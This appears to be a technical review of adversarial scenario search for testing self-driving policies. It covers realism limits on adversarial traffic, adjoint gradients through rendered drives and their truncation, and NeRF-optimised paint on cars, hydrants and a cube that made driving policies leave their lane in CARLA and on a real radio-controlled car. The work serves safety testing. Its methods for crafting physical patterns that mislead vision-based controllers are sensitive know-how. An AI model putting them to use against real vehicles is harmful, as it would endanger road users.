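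Recorded traffic can be an unreliable source of limits. In *AdvDO*, which attacks the part of a driving system that predicts where other cars will go, Cao, Xiao and colleagues found accelerations of over 20 m/s² in the nuScenes driving dataset, although they put the maximum for a top sports car at around 10 m/s². The recorded positions are half a second apart, and calculating acceleration from them magnifies any error in them. If one position is half a metre out, the calculated acceleration is wrong by 4 m/s². A search that takes its limits from such data can therefore include cars that accelerate harder than any real car.

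Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a denser path that a real vehicle could drive, close to the recorded positions. They then adjust the adversary's commands using gradients, with projection to keep each command within a range based on vehicle dynamics.

Limits can also be too tight. *AdvSim* limits an adversary's braking and acceleration to 2 m/s², so it cannot test how a policy responds when the car ahead makes an emergency stop. Nie and colleagues use a soft penalty that becomes steep only above about 7 m/s². They also penalise a car for turning quickly while barely moving, because they found that aggressive searches for collisions can produce cars that spin on the spot.

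### The road and the rest of the traffic

Without a map constraint, an adversary can often reach the ego vehicle most easily by driving straight at it across a pavement or a central reservation. *KING* discourages this with an off-road penalty, which guides the gradient search, and then rejects any run in which an adversary still leaves the road.

Nie and colleagues argue that a penalty is unsuitable here because a path through a building is invalid, not just less desirable. Their method, SAGE, uses pairs of paths, with the better one marked, to train a neural network that generates the adversary's path. Any path that stays on the road and avoids other vehicles ranks above any path that doesn't, however dangerous the second one is. The score for danger and realism decides the ranking only when both paths are valid.

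In their experiments, nearly 90% of the paths generated under this strict rule were valid. The share was lower with a weighted penalty, and it fell sharply with no map constraint, as the network learned to take shortcuts off the road. Some paths were invalid even under the strict rule because it applies to the training examples and not to the network's output, so a tester who needs every scenario to be valid still has to check each one.

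*AdvSim* does enforce its limits on the output, by a combination of rejection and projection. For each car it intends to alter, it first draws 200,000 random paths from the bicycle model. It throws out those that leave the road, hit another road user or hit the path that the human driver took in the ego vehicle's place. If fewer than 100 paths survive, it picks a different car. During the search, it replaces each candidate path $q$ with the nearest member of the surviving set $\mathcal Q$:

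$$\Pi(q)=\arg\min_{q'\in\mathcal Q}\lVert q'-q\rVert_2 .$$

Every path the search tests has therefore already passed the checks. However, the search is coarse because many different candidates can map to the same surviving path. A small change in the commands often leaves the path unchanged but sometimes changes it a lot. This does little harm to the black-box search that *AdvSim* uses, but a gradient search would have almost no slope to follow.

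Ruling out paths that hit the human driver's original path also makes the deviation term meaningful. If the original path is still free of collisions in the altered scene, a system that leaves it and crashes had a safe alternative. But the rule also excludes some useful tests. If an altered car brakes in the lane ahead and the human's path would now end in a collision, *AdvSim* discards the scenario, even though an attentive driver could have slowed down.

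The search needs a separate limit on crashes among the other vehicles. Without one, it could make two adversaries collide in front of the ego vehicle, which would then hit the wreckage. But keeping several adversaries apart makes the search harder. In *AdvSim*'s tests, altering two cars produced collisions in 33.5% of scenes, while altering five produced them in only 26.9%. *AdvSim* suggests that physically plausible combinations become harder to find as more cars are altered.

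### Limits on paint and position

The cost in the 2023 study has no term for an object's appearance, so Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues had to limit appearance in other ways. They kept the colour grid fairly coarse, with up to 128 cells along each side for the car and 64 for the hydrant. If the car's grid spans four metres, each cell is about three centimetres wide. Finer grids led to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a camera image has too few pixels to show fine detail. A search can exploit these patterns, but they change with every small shift in the camera's position, so they would be unlikely to work outside the simulator. The team also made each point the same colour from every direction. Otherwise, the search could produce a surface that looks different at every step of the approach, which ordinary paint could not reproduce.

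These limits keep the pattern smooth enough to still work when the view changes, but they don't make it look like anything a person would choose for a car. A tester who wants ordinary-looking paint has to add that requirement separately, for instance by allowing only colours that manufacturers sell, and should expect weaker attacks.

Object positions also need a limit, because a search that can place a fire hydrant anywhere can put it in the lane. The policy then has to steer around it, and the cost registers a large deviation even though the policy is driving well. Keeping every object clear of the lane ensures that deviation still indicates error.

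### Attack strength against realism

A path can be physically possible and stay on the road but still be one no driver would take. Cao and colleagues therefore keep the adversary's path close to the recorded one, with a penalty that grows once it strays beyond a set distance. They also want a failure to indicate a fault in the predictor, which requires that a small change cause a large error. If the search changes a car's past movements so much that the car appears to be about to turn, a different prediction may be correct.

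Searching within a model trained on recorded traffic, as Guo and colleagues do, does not guarantee realism either. According to Cao and colleagues, STRIVE, a method of this kind, can produce cars driving on the wrong side of the road, because the search may reach settings of the model that do not correspond to any real traffic.

Nie and colleagues let the tester adjust the balance after training. They start from a network that predicts how traffic moves and train two copies of it. One copy gives danger a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reverses the weights. If $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ and $\theta_{\text{real}}$ are the parameters of the two trained networks, the tester picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and uses a network with parameters

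$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{adv}} .$$

The blended network generates several paths, and one is selected by a score that uses weights chosen by the tester. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces nonsense, but it works here, Nie and colleagues argue, because both copies started from the same trained network and have changed little since.

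They tested the method on 370 recorded scenes. When the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, the collision rate rose from 16% at the most realistic setting to 50% at the middle setting and 76% at the most aggressive. The middle setting reduced realism very little, raising the penalty for unnatural behaviour from 0.33 to 0.48, but the penalty reached 1.43 at the aggressive setting.

The middle setting was much less effective against a policy that could react than against the replayed car, raising the collision rate only from 11% to 14%. Reaching 28% required the most aggressive setting, which had about three times the middle setting's behaviour penalty. The extra collisions with the replayed car at low penalty probably came from mild manoeuvres that any reacting driver could avoid.

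CAT, an earlier method that picks the path most likely to cause a collision, hit the reacting policy in 30% of scenes, hardly more often than SAGE at full strength. Its behaviour penalty was 8.2, compared with 1.5 for SAGE, so most of its extra strangeness produced almost no additional collisions with a policy that reacts. But Nie and colleagues measured realism with the same penalty they had used to train SAGE, which favours SAGE. They also compared each method's overall spread of accelerations with that in recordings of real traffic, and CAT's was closer. They interpret SAGE's larger difference from the recordings as a sign that it finds rare but coherent behaviour, though it could equally mean that the penalty leaves out some of what makes driving look normal.

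## Computing the gradient through a whole drive

The gradient of the cost gives the direction in which to change θ. One backward pass through the time steps computes the derivative of the cost with respect to every colour value, about five million of them for the hydrant in the 2023 study.

In each round of the search, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues roll out the policy in the surrogate scene and record the car's state at every step. They then work backwards through the drive, calculating how much a small change in each state would have altered the rest of the total. They combine these sensitivities with the paint's effect on the steering to get the gradient. Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, then updates the colours. Each search in CARLA's surrogate scene ran for 50 rounds.

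### The adjoint equations

The backward pass follows from the Lagrangian, the usual tool for optimisation under equality constraints. Each constraint $x_t=F(x_{t-1},\theta)$ gets a multiplier $\lambda_t$, and the products join the cost:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=0}^{T}C(x_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t^\top\big(x_t-F(x_{t-1},\theta)\big).$$

Every rollout satisfies the constraints, so the brackets are zero and $\mathcal L$ equals $J$ whatever the multipliers are. That leaves the tester free to choose convenient ones. A change in θ affects $\mathcal L$ directly, through $F$, and indirectly, through all the states. The indirect part vanishes if the derivative of $\mathcal L$ with respect to every $x_t$ is zero, which requires

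$$\lambda_T=-\Big(\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_T}\Big)^{\!\top},\qquad \lambda_t=-\Big(\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}+\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Each multiplier depends only on the one after it, so the calculation starts at the end of the drive. If the starting state is fixed, the gradient is then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t^\top\,\frac{\partial F(x_{t-1},\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

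The $\lambda_t$ are the adjoint variables. With these signs and the cost defined as negative deviation, $\lambda_t$ is how much a small nudge to the car at step $t$ would increase the deviation from step $t$ to the end.

The derivatives of $F$ come from the chain rule through the camera, policy and car. Writing subscripts for derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=f_u\,\pi_o\,h_\theta,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}=f_x+f_u\,\pi_o\,h_x.$$

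In the left-hand formula, paint changes the pixels, the pixels change the steering, and the steering changes the car's next state. In the right-hand formula, $f_x$ is purely geometric; for example, a car pointing left keeps moving left. The other term captures how the policy steers differently when the car has moved and its view has changed.

Software never builds these matrices in full. For the hydrant, $\partial F/\partial\theta$ would have about 15 million entries at every step. Instead, it multiplies the three numbers in $\lambda_t$ by $f_u$ to get one number for the steering, uses $\pi_o$ to turn that into a number for each pixel, and then uses $h_\theta$ to turn those into a number for each entry in the colour grid.

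Every link has to be differentiable, but it need not be a neural network. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, computed a gradient through a model-predictive controller, which finds each command by solving a small optimisation problem. The problem was convex, and existing software can differentiate its solution with respect to its inputs, so they could trace the control cost back through the controller, planner and vision network to the scene parameters. But their cost covers a path planned from a single image, so the gradient does not have to pass through a series of camera views.

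### Why the method saves memory

Ordinary backpropagation, the method built into deep learning software, gives the same derivatives as the adjoint equations but differs in what the computer has to store. It keeps every intermediate result of the forward calculation until the backward pass uses it. Rendering produces many of these results, because the 2023 renderer computes each pixel by adding up colour and density at points along a ray from the camera.

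The camera on the team's radio-controlled car has 366 by 188 pixels. If the renderer samples 100 points per ray and stores 50 four-byte numbers for each point, one frame takes up about 1.4 gigabytes of memory. A drive of 100 frames takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card holds.

The adjoint method stores only the states during the rollout, which is 300 numbers for 100 steps. During the backward pass, it rerenders the frames one at a time from the stored states. For each frame, it calculates the contribution to the gradient, adds it to a running total and discards the rest. Peak memory is therefore about that of a single frame, however long the drive. Rendering each frame twice adds computation time.

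The adjoint has one component for each number in the state, so it has three here. Giving the policy memory or adding other moving cars would enlarge the state, but even a few thousand extra numbers per step would be small compared with a rendered frame.

### A lane-keeping example

A car on a straight road has sideways offset $y$ from the lane centre and heading $\psi$, measured as the sideways distance it gains in one step. The policy steers back towards the centre, and the scenario adds a constant steering error θ:

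$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\psi_t,\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-0.2y_t-0.6\psi_t+\theta.$$

The car starts at zero, and the cost over four steps is $J=-(y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4)$. There is no need for absolute values because a positive θ keeps the car on one side of the centre. In matrix form, with $x_t=(y_t,\psi_t)$,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\theta,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

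and the backward recursion becomes $\lambda_t=(1,0)+A^\top\lambda_{t+1}$, starting from $\lambda_4=(1,0)$. The table also shows the rollout for θ = 0.1 and, in the last column, the adjoints without the policy's reaction, which matter below.

| Step | $y_t$ | $\psi_t$ | $\lambda_t$ | $\lambda_t$ without the policy's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | (3.32, 3.76) | (4, 6) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | (2.8, 2.4) | (3, 3) |
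| 3 | 0.24 | 0.136 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | 0.376 | 0.106 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The error θ enters through the heading, so the gradient is minus the sum of the second components, $dJ/d\theta=-(3.76+2.4+1+0)=-7.16$. This agrees with the rollout at θ = 0.1, where the offsets add up to 0.716. That is exactly 0.1 × 7.16 because the system is linear.

The same check works on a real scene. A tester can shift θ slightly in a chosen direction, rerun the drive and compare the change in cost with the change the gradient predicts. Each direction requires one extra rollout, so checking five million colours separately is impractical, but a few directions are enough to expose a programming error.

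### Leaving out the effect of the car's pose on its view

The 2023 study does not use the full gradient. It treats the car's pose (its position and heading) as a constant whenever the pose enters the renderer:

$$o_t=h\big(\text{stopgrad}(x_t),\theta\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and sets its derivative to zero in the backward pass. The rollout is therefore unchanged, and the policy still corrects the car's course. But setting $h_x$ to zero in the backward pass removes the whole reaction term $f_u\,\pi_o\,h_x$, so the gradient is computed as if the steering never responded to the car being pushed off its path.

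In the lane-keeping example, this replaces $A$ with $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ in the backward pass. The gradient becomes −(6 + 3 + 1 + 0) = −10, which has the right sign but is 40% too large in magnitude. The error grows with the number of steps. Over 50 steps, the truncated gradient is −20,825, while the true gradient is about −240 because the policy settles at a constant offset of 5θ.

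An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels an error in the gradient's overall size. It can't correct the relative weights of different time steps, and the truncated gradient gives early pushes too much weight. Suppose a patch of paint pushes the steering left by 1 unit at step 0 and right by 1.8 units at step 1. With the full adjoints, the effect of strengthening the patch on the total leftward offset is 3.76 − 1.8 × 2.4 = −0.56. With the truncated adjoints, it is 6 − 1.8 × 3 = +0.6, so the search would change the patch in the wrong direction.

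The error is clearest for a single push early in a longer drive. If the steering error acts only at step 0 and the tester measures the offset at step 9, the truncated gradient gives an effect of +8, as if the car had kept its new heading for eight steps. The true effect is −0.15, because by step 9 the policy has steered the car back and slightly overshot to the other side.

The missing term describes how the view would change because earlier steps of the attack had already turned the car a little. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues cut it because, they report, including it leads to a very non-smooth loss that is no use for finding practical attacks. That wording is a little loose, since the cut leaves the loss itself unchanged and every rollout still includes the policy's corrections. The cut replaces an erratic local gradient with a steadier direction, but it introduces the errors above.

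The steadiness arises because, for a car at constant speed, the only coupling in $f_x$ is from heading to position. Without the reaction term, sensitivities can therefore grow linearly with the number of steps but not exponentially. Gradients also suit paint because, with the camera held still, each pixel is a weighted average of the grid colours and changes smoothly with them.

*KING* (Hanselmann et al.), where the search controls other cars, drops the same gradient path through the renderer and policy. *Closed-loop policy optimisation for cylinder wake control via differentiable simulation* (2026), a fluid-dynamics project, cuts the gradient at the sensor readings that enter the policy.

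The clearest measurement of how much cutting the gradient hurts performance comes from a drone experiment. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained a policy to make a simulated quadrotor follow a moving target for 32 steps. Stopping the gradient at every observation, with the rollout calculation unchanged, raised the final tracking error by an average of 51% to 107%, depending on how well the policy could observe its speed. The policy did worse in every training run. They suggest this is probably because the gradient no longer includes how the policy's reactions affect later states.

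That figure probably overstates how much truncating the gradient harms a scenario search. Training a controller means learning the corrections that truncation removes, but a search needs only a direction that makes the drive worse, and the next rollout shows whether it did. The truncated gradient was good enough for the 2023 searches to find large deviations on all three CARLA routes. Without a matching search that used the full gradient, we can't tell how many worse failures they missed.

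### Gradients over long drives

Restoring the missing term means the gradient can again grow or shrink exponentially over a long drive. The effect of a push at step $k$ on the state at step $t$ is a product of matrices, one for each step in between. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the failure of long gradients to this product. After 100 steps, a disturbance multiplied by 1.1 at each step is almost 14,000 times its original size, while one multiplied by 0.9 is less than 0.003% of its original size.

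In the lane-keeping example the factor is about 0.77, the size of the eigenvalues of $A$, because the policy steers back towards the centre. Paint in an early frame then has almost no effect on the car's position 50 steps later, so the correct gradient is near zero, which gives the search little guidance. If the search finds paint that reverses the policy's response to being off centre, from −0.2 to +0.2, the factor rises to 1.24 and a disturbance grows more than 40,000-fold in 50 steps. So gradients can become hardest to manage just as the search succeeds. Metz and colleagues similarly note that optimisation often moves a system towards its unstable regions.

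*Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, links the same product to the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It also gives a quicker test, which predicts that the product diverges if the geometric mean of the matrices' largest singular values exceeds one. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. This test can give false positives. The matrix $A$ has a largest singular value of 1.42, yet disturbances in the example die away because $A$ turns a stretched vector towards a direction that it then shrinks.

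A huge gradient can be perfectly correct and still useless. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the function

$$\ell(x)=0.1\sin(xw/\pi)+(x/10)^2+0.1,$$

a wide bowl with ripples on it. If $w$ is 100, the ripples are only 0.1 high, but their slope reaches 3.2, while the slope of the bowl at $x=5$ is 0.1. The exact derivative describes the nearest ripple and gives almost no information about the bowl.

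They found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. Over a few steps, the loss varied smoothly with the policy's parameters, but over longer runs it became jagged. Averaging over random runs smoothed the loss, yet the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

One remedy is to end the backward pass early. The cylinder-wake project splits its simulation into windows and stops the gradient at each boundary. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes a refinement that uses a second neural network to estimate the cost beyond the boundary, which the calculation would otherwise ignore. In the lane-keeping example, only about 8% of a disturbance's size remains after ten steps, so a 20-step window would miss very little of its effect. If the policy has stopped correcting, the same window would miss most of the effect.

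A gentler option is to weaken the gradient at every step. *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), on drones that fly through narrow openings, multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\alpha\Delta t}$ at each step of the motion. In their quadrotor tests, Li and colleagues used a factor of 0.8 per step, which leaves about 11% after ten steps. Damping limits the gradient's size but doesn't restore missing information. If a tester applied the 0.8 factor to the truncated gradient in the single-push example, +8 would shrink to +1.3 and still have the wrong sign.

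Over a long enough drive, both the full gradient and one cut between time steps can become unreliable. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) compares the two in neural networks that stand in for physics simulators. It argues that the error from cutting grows with the square of the number of steps, and that the full gradient explodes if the system is chaotic.

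### Jumps that a derivative misses

A small change can have a large effect, as when a car that would have cleared a bumper by a centimetre clips it and stops or spins. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a step function that is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, like a cost that records only whether the cars collided. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. A tester who averages the derivative over many random drives therefore gets zero, even though the collision rate depends on θ, and the samples show no variation that would reveal the error.

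Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the average correct in principle, but only with enough samples. Suppose the derivative is 100 in one drive out of 100 and zero in the rest, so its true average is 1. There is about a 60% chance that fifty random drives will all give zero. Suh and colleagues use the term empirical bias for this situation, in which the samples vary little but are far from the true average.

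Cameras also add jumps. At the edge of a solid object such as the hydrant, a small movement can switch a pixel from showing the object to showing the road behind it. An object outside the frame contributes no gradient, even if a slight turn would bring it into view. The 2023 paper's volume renderer avoids hard edges by letting density fall off gradually. But when it combines an object with the background, it still orders the two by distance along each ray, and that order can flip.

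For paint, these jumps enter only through the car's pose, and the stop-gradient removes that dependence from the backward pass. The jumps still affect a search over object positions because θ itself moves the edges, and the 2023 team found the loss extremely irregular in that case.

### Several starts, several poses and mixed estimators

The tester can start the search from several values of θ and keep the worst drive found, which guards against both bad gradients and poor local optima.

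Averaging over the car's initial pose changes the optimisation problem. For the radio-controlled car, the search optimised a single pattern across random starting poses with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the planned one. Ripples that depend on the exact pose tend to cancel, and the failures that remain are less fragile. However, averaging exact gradients does not solve the problem of jumps, and if the gradients explode, a stable average may require an impractical number of poses.

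Sampling can supply what the derivative misses. The tester adds a small random nudge $w_t$, with variance $\sigma^2$, to the steering at every step and observes how the total cost changes. Over $N$ drives, Suh and colleagues' sampling estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g_0=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(J_i-b)\sum_t\Big(\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}w^i_t,$$

where $b$ is the cost of the drive without nudges. Nudges that happened to make the drive worse show which way to push the steering, and $\partial u_t/\partial\theta$ converts that into changes in θ. Suh and colleagues derived the formula for training policies, but it would also suit a search over paint. The derivative $\partial u_t/\partial\theta$ holds the car's pose fixed, just as the 2023 study does, while the measured costs include all the policy's corrections. And the noise goes into one steering command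 per step instead of five million colours. If the policy is a black box, this derivative isn't available, and the tester has to add noise to θ itself.

The drawback is high variance. The formula gives the correct −0.15 on average in the single-push example. But with random nudges at all nine steps, a tester would need more than a thousand drives to distinguish −0.15 from zero with 95% confidence.

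Suh and colleagues therefore combine the sampling estimate with $\hat g_1$, the average of the exact gradients:

$$\hat g=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0.$$

If $s_0^2$ and $s_1^2$ are the sample variances of the two estimates, the weight $\alpha=s_0^2/(s_0^2+s_1^2)$ minimises the variance of the mixture. Empirical bias can make $s_1^2$ misleadingly small, so the method also limits $\alpha$. Let $B$ be the distance between the two estimates, $\varepsilon$ a bound on the error of $\hat g_0$, and $\gamma$ the largest error the tester accepts. If $\alpha B$ exceeds $\gamma-\varepsilon$, the method lowers $\alpha$ to $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/B$. If $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, it uses sampling only.

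In a task where one block pushes another, exact gradients did better than sampling when the contact was soft and worse when it was a hundred times stiffer. The mixture matched the better of the two in each case. In a simplified tennis game with 200 time steps, exact gradients produced a controller that still missed many balls, while sampling and the mixture succeeded.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and found the safeguard hard to use. The suitable value of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. In some tasks with only ten samples, the method used sampling alone and discarded good gradients. Their replacement compares the spread of the costs with the spread of the gradients. If the costs vary widely while the gradients hardly differ, the cost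 probably jumps somewhere between the samples, and the method switches to sampling. One setting worked for all the tasks from the 2022 study.

On three standard robot-control tasks, however, detecting jumps did not help. Weighting the two estimates by their variances separately at each time step matched or beat the alternatives, even after Onoda and colleagues made the contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer in two of the tasks. They conclude that the main problem in these tasks was noisy gradients, not hidden jumps.

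None of these tasks involved a camera or a driving policy, so the best mixture for a scenario search is an open question. The small-sample results are the most relevant, because each sample requires rendering an entire drive. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues mention mixed estimators only as a possible extension for policies they cannot differentiate. The case for trying these estimators on differentiable policies is at least as good, since sampling would restore the corrections that the paper's gradient leaves out.

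## Searching over the appearance of roadside objects

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues ran the gradient search on two cars and three fire hydrants beside a junction in CARLA, and then on a patterned square beside an indoor track for a radio-controlled car. In both trials, they trained the surrogate on images from many known camera positions and searched inside it for colours that made the policy go wrong. They then put the coloured objects back into the original scene to see whether the policy still went wrong.

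### How the surrogate draws an image

The surrogate is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a function fitted to photographs that gives a density $\sigma$ and a colour $L$ for every point in space. Density measures how strongly a point blocks light, so it is zero in clear air and high on bodywork. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera position $p$ in direction $d$ and adds up the colours it meets:

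$$I(p,d)=\int_0^{R}\sigma(p+rd)\,\exp\Big(-\int_0^{r}\sigma(p+sd)\,ds\Big)\,L(p+rd,-d)\,dr .$$

Here $R$ is the far end of the ray, and the exponential is the fraction of light from distance $r$ that gets past everything in front of it. In a haze with a density of 2 per metre, 37% of the light gets through half a metre and 14% through a whole metre. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues omit the minus sign in the exponent in both the 2023 paper and the January 2024 revision. Without it, a point one metre into the haze would count 7.4 times as much as a point at the front, and objects would show through whatever hid them. The error is presumably only in the text, since the published images look normal.

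In practice the renderer replaces the integral with a sum over sample points. Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, who used radiance fields to attack object detectors, give the sum with the correct sign:

$$I=\sum_k T_k\big(1-e^{-\sigma_k\Delta_k}\big)c_k,\qquad T_k=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<k}\sigma_j\Delta_j\Big),$$

where $c_k$ is the colour at sample $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the distance to the next sample. If each of three samples blocks half the light that reaches it, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the remaining 0.125 comes from whatever lies behind. The weights depend only on density. A search that changes only colour therefore has very simple derivatives: brightening the first sample by 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.05.

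The original radiance fields run a neural network at every sample point, and the 2023 team found that computing gradients through them took too much time and memory. They used Instant-NGP, a faster version that stores most of the information on grids of several resolutions and decodes it with a small network. For the objects, they removed the small network too, leaving only the grid of colours that the search adjusts.

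These values describe the light leaving the surface towards the camera, with the illumination already included, rather than a pigment. Real paint mixed to match them would look darker in the shade and paler in direct sun, which the search does not account for.

### Inserting the cars and hydrants

The background and each object have their own radiance fields. For every pixel, the renderer gets three numbers from each field: a colour $c$, an opacity $\alpha$ (the share of light that the field blocks along the ray) and a depth $z$ (the average distance at which the ray stops). It calls the field with the smaller depth the foreground, $f$, and the other the background, $b$, and blends them:

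$$c=\frac{\alpha_f c_f+(1-\alpha_f)\,\alpha_b c_b}{\alpha_f+(1-\alpha_f)\,\alpha_b}.$$

A solid hydrant eight metres away hides the road at 12 metres, and a wall at six metres hides the hydrant. At the hydrant's soft edge, where $\alpha_f$ might be 0.3, the pixel takes 30% of its colour from the hydrant and 70% from the road. (The paper's appendix defines $\alpha$ as the fraction of light that gets through, but the blending formula works only if $\alpha$ is the fraction blocked.) If there are several objects, the renderer repeats the blend for each one.

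Blending by depth keeps the objects in the right place as the camera moves, but it adds no shadow under a hydrant or reflection on a car door. The tests in CARLA have the same limitation, because the team pasted the neural renderer's pixels over CARLA's frames rather than rebuilding the repainted objects as CARLA models. They treated the objects as fully opaque and drew them wherever they were nearer than the scene. The objects therefore look the same in the surrogate and in CARLA, and only the surroundings differ. Moving a failure from the surrogate to CARLA mainly tests whether the surrogate copied the background well enough, and gives little evidence on whether the same paint would cause failures under another renderer's lighting.

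### The junction and the policy

The CARLA scene is a three-way junction with routes going straight on, right and left. The team fitted the background to 1,800 images that covered it densely. They took the shapes of the car and the hydrant from Objaverse, a public library of 3D models, and placed the five objects by hand. The paper mentions optimising the objects' positions as well as their colours in this experiment. However, the appendix lists only colour values as search parameters and reports the position searches separately, so the main results probably come from changing colours alone.

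The team also trained the driving policy themselves. It is a convolutional network based on a design that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2016, with larger final layers and an extra input for the intended direction. The policy was trained to imitate a lane-following controller that was given the car's exact position. Some training drives started away from the lane centre, and the images included random noise. This trained the policy to recover from small errors, which makes its failures more informative than those of a policy trained only on perfect driving.

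Its 180,000 training images included 120,000 from CARLA and 60,000 from the surrogate. The surrogate images were meant to keep the policy from failing just because the surrogate looked slightly different from CARLA. This is sensible in a research project but awkward for anyone testing a finished product. Fine-tuning on surrogate images changes the policy under test, but without it, some of the deviation in the surrogate may be a reaction to blurred edges or odd textures.

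With Adam's step size at 0.1, a 50-round gradient search could not move any colour value by much more than 5. For comparison, the team drew 50 random paint schemes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, chosen to match the range of the gradient results. They simulated a drive past each scheme in the surrogate and kept the worst. They repeated both methods from five random seeds.

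### How much of the deviation carried over to CARLA

The table gives the total cross-track error, as a mean and standard deviation over the five seeds.

| Paint and scene | Straight | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, CARLA | 1166 | 1315 | 1448 |
| Random, surrogate | 1132 ± 7 | 2084 ± 10 | 1460 ± 8 |
| Random, CARLA | 1193 ± 19 | 1476 ± 12 | 1158 ± 163 |
| Gradient, surrogate | 2347 ± 49 | 4105 ± 847 | 4125 ± 124 |
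| Gradient, CARLA | 1702 ± 160 | 2101 ± 75 | 2240 ± 574 |

In CARLA, paint optimised with gradients raised the total by 46% on the straight road, 60% on the right turn and 55% on the left turn. Random paint raised it by 2% and 12% on the first two routes and lowered it by 20% on the left turn. Random search does badly when it has millions of colour values to choose.

Much of the effect did not transfer from the surrogate to CARLA. On the straight road, the optimised paint added 1,181 to the undisturbed total deviation in the surrogate and 536 in CARLA, so about 45% of the extra deviation carried over. The share was 28% for the right turn and 30% for the left turn.

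All three shares use the undisturbed drive in CARLA as the baseline for both scenes, because the paper gives no undisturbed figure for the surrogate. The choice of baseline matters on the right turn, where random paint scored 2,084 in the surrogate with a spread of only 10. Such a large and constant deviation probably comes from the surrogate's rendering of that turn rather than from the random colours, since the same objects added little in CARLA. Using the randomly painted drive in each scene as that scene's baseline gives shares of 42%, 31% and 41%. More than half the extra deviation disappeared by either method.

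Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the loss to visual imperfections in the surrogate. The closed loop could amplify their effect, because a car that leaves its lane in the surrogate moves towards views that are less common in the training data of both the renderer and the policy, and may then stray further.

The surrogate's score is also a poor predictor of which paint scheme will do the most harm in the target scene. On the right turn, the five optimised schemes differed widely in the surrogate, with a standard deviation of 847, but hardly at all in CARLA, where it was 75. On the left turn, they were almost equally strong in the surrogate but very unequal in CARLA. A tester should therefore try several schemes in the target scene instead of only the top one.

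The patterns themselves were fairly smooth, whereas attacks on single frames tend to produce fine speckle, as Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues note.

### The small car in a real room

For the physical test, the team drove a radio-controlled car around a square track marked on the floor in green tape. They fitted the surrogate to 2,161 phone images, some taken on foot and others with the phone mounted on the car. They then trained the policy on 9,584 real images and 12,000 surrogate images. As before, the policy learned to imitate a controller that knew the car's position, this time from a motion-capture system.

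Complicated objects are hard to paint accurately, so the search optimised the colours of a cube at one corner of the track, where it would be in the camera's view during the turn. The team then tested one flat face of the cube on the real car in two ways. In the overlay test, a remote computer drew the face's pattern into each camera image at the tracked position of a green target, and the policy steered using the altered image. In the monitor test, a 27-inch screen at the corner displayed the same pattern to the camera.

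The undisturbed car scored 48. Random patterns scored 46 as an overlay and 47 on the monitor, and none pushed the car off the track in five attempts. The optimised pattern scored 157 in the surrogate, 248 ± 72 as an overlay and 76 ± 48 on the monitor. The surrogate underestimated the overlay's effect, although the car, floor, room and camera noise in the overlay test were real.

The overlay and monitor tests used the same pattern and the same car, but in the monitor test the camera had to photograph the pattern. This step cut the extra deviation by 86%, from 200 to 28. The team suspects the screen's display properties, which can change how the pattern looks. A screen's brightness and colour also vary with the viewing angle, and a camera adjusts its exposure to a bright object. The search had allowed for different starting positions of the car but not for different brightness or colours, so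 it did not favour patterns that would still work after such changes.

The increase of 28 had a standard deviation of 48, which suggests that the monitor usually had little effect and sometimes a large one. Four runs near 55 and one near 160, for example, would give about this mean and spread. This fits the report that the car occasionally understeered and left the track. The result shows that a pattern found entirely in a surrogate can make a real vehicle fail, but it does not support expecting the failure on any particular drive. The study also did not include a test of a painted object.

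### Moving the objects as well as painting them

The cost does not vary smoothly with the objects' positions, so the team searched over them from several random starts, using 50 rollouts in total, and optimised the colours at the same time. The policy was also harder to make fail, because the team had retrained it on the earlier paint failures and on objects in random positions. Its undisturbed totals differ from the earlier ones, notably on the right turn, where the total rose from 1,315 to 1,648.

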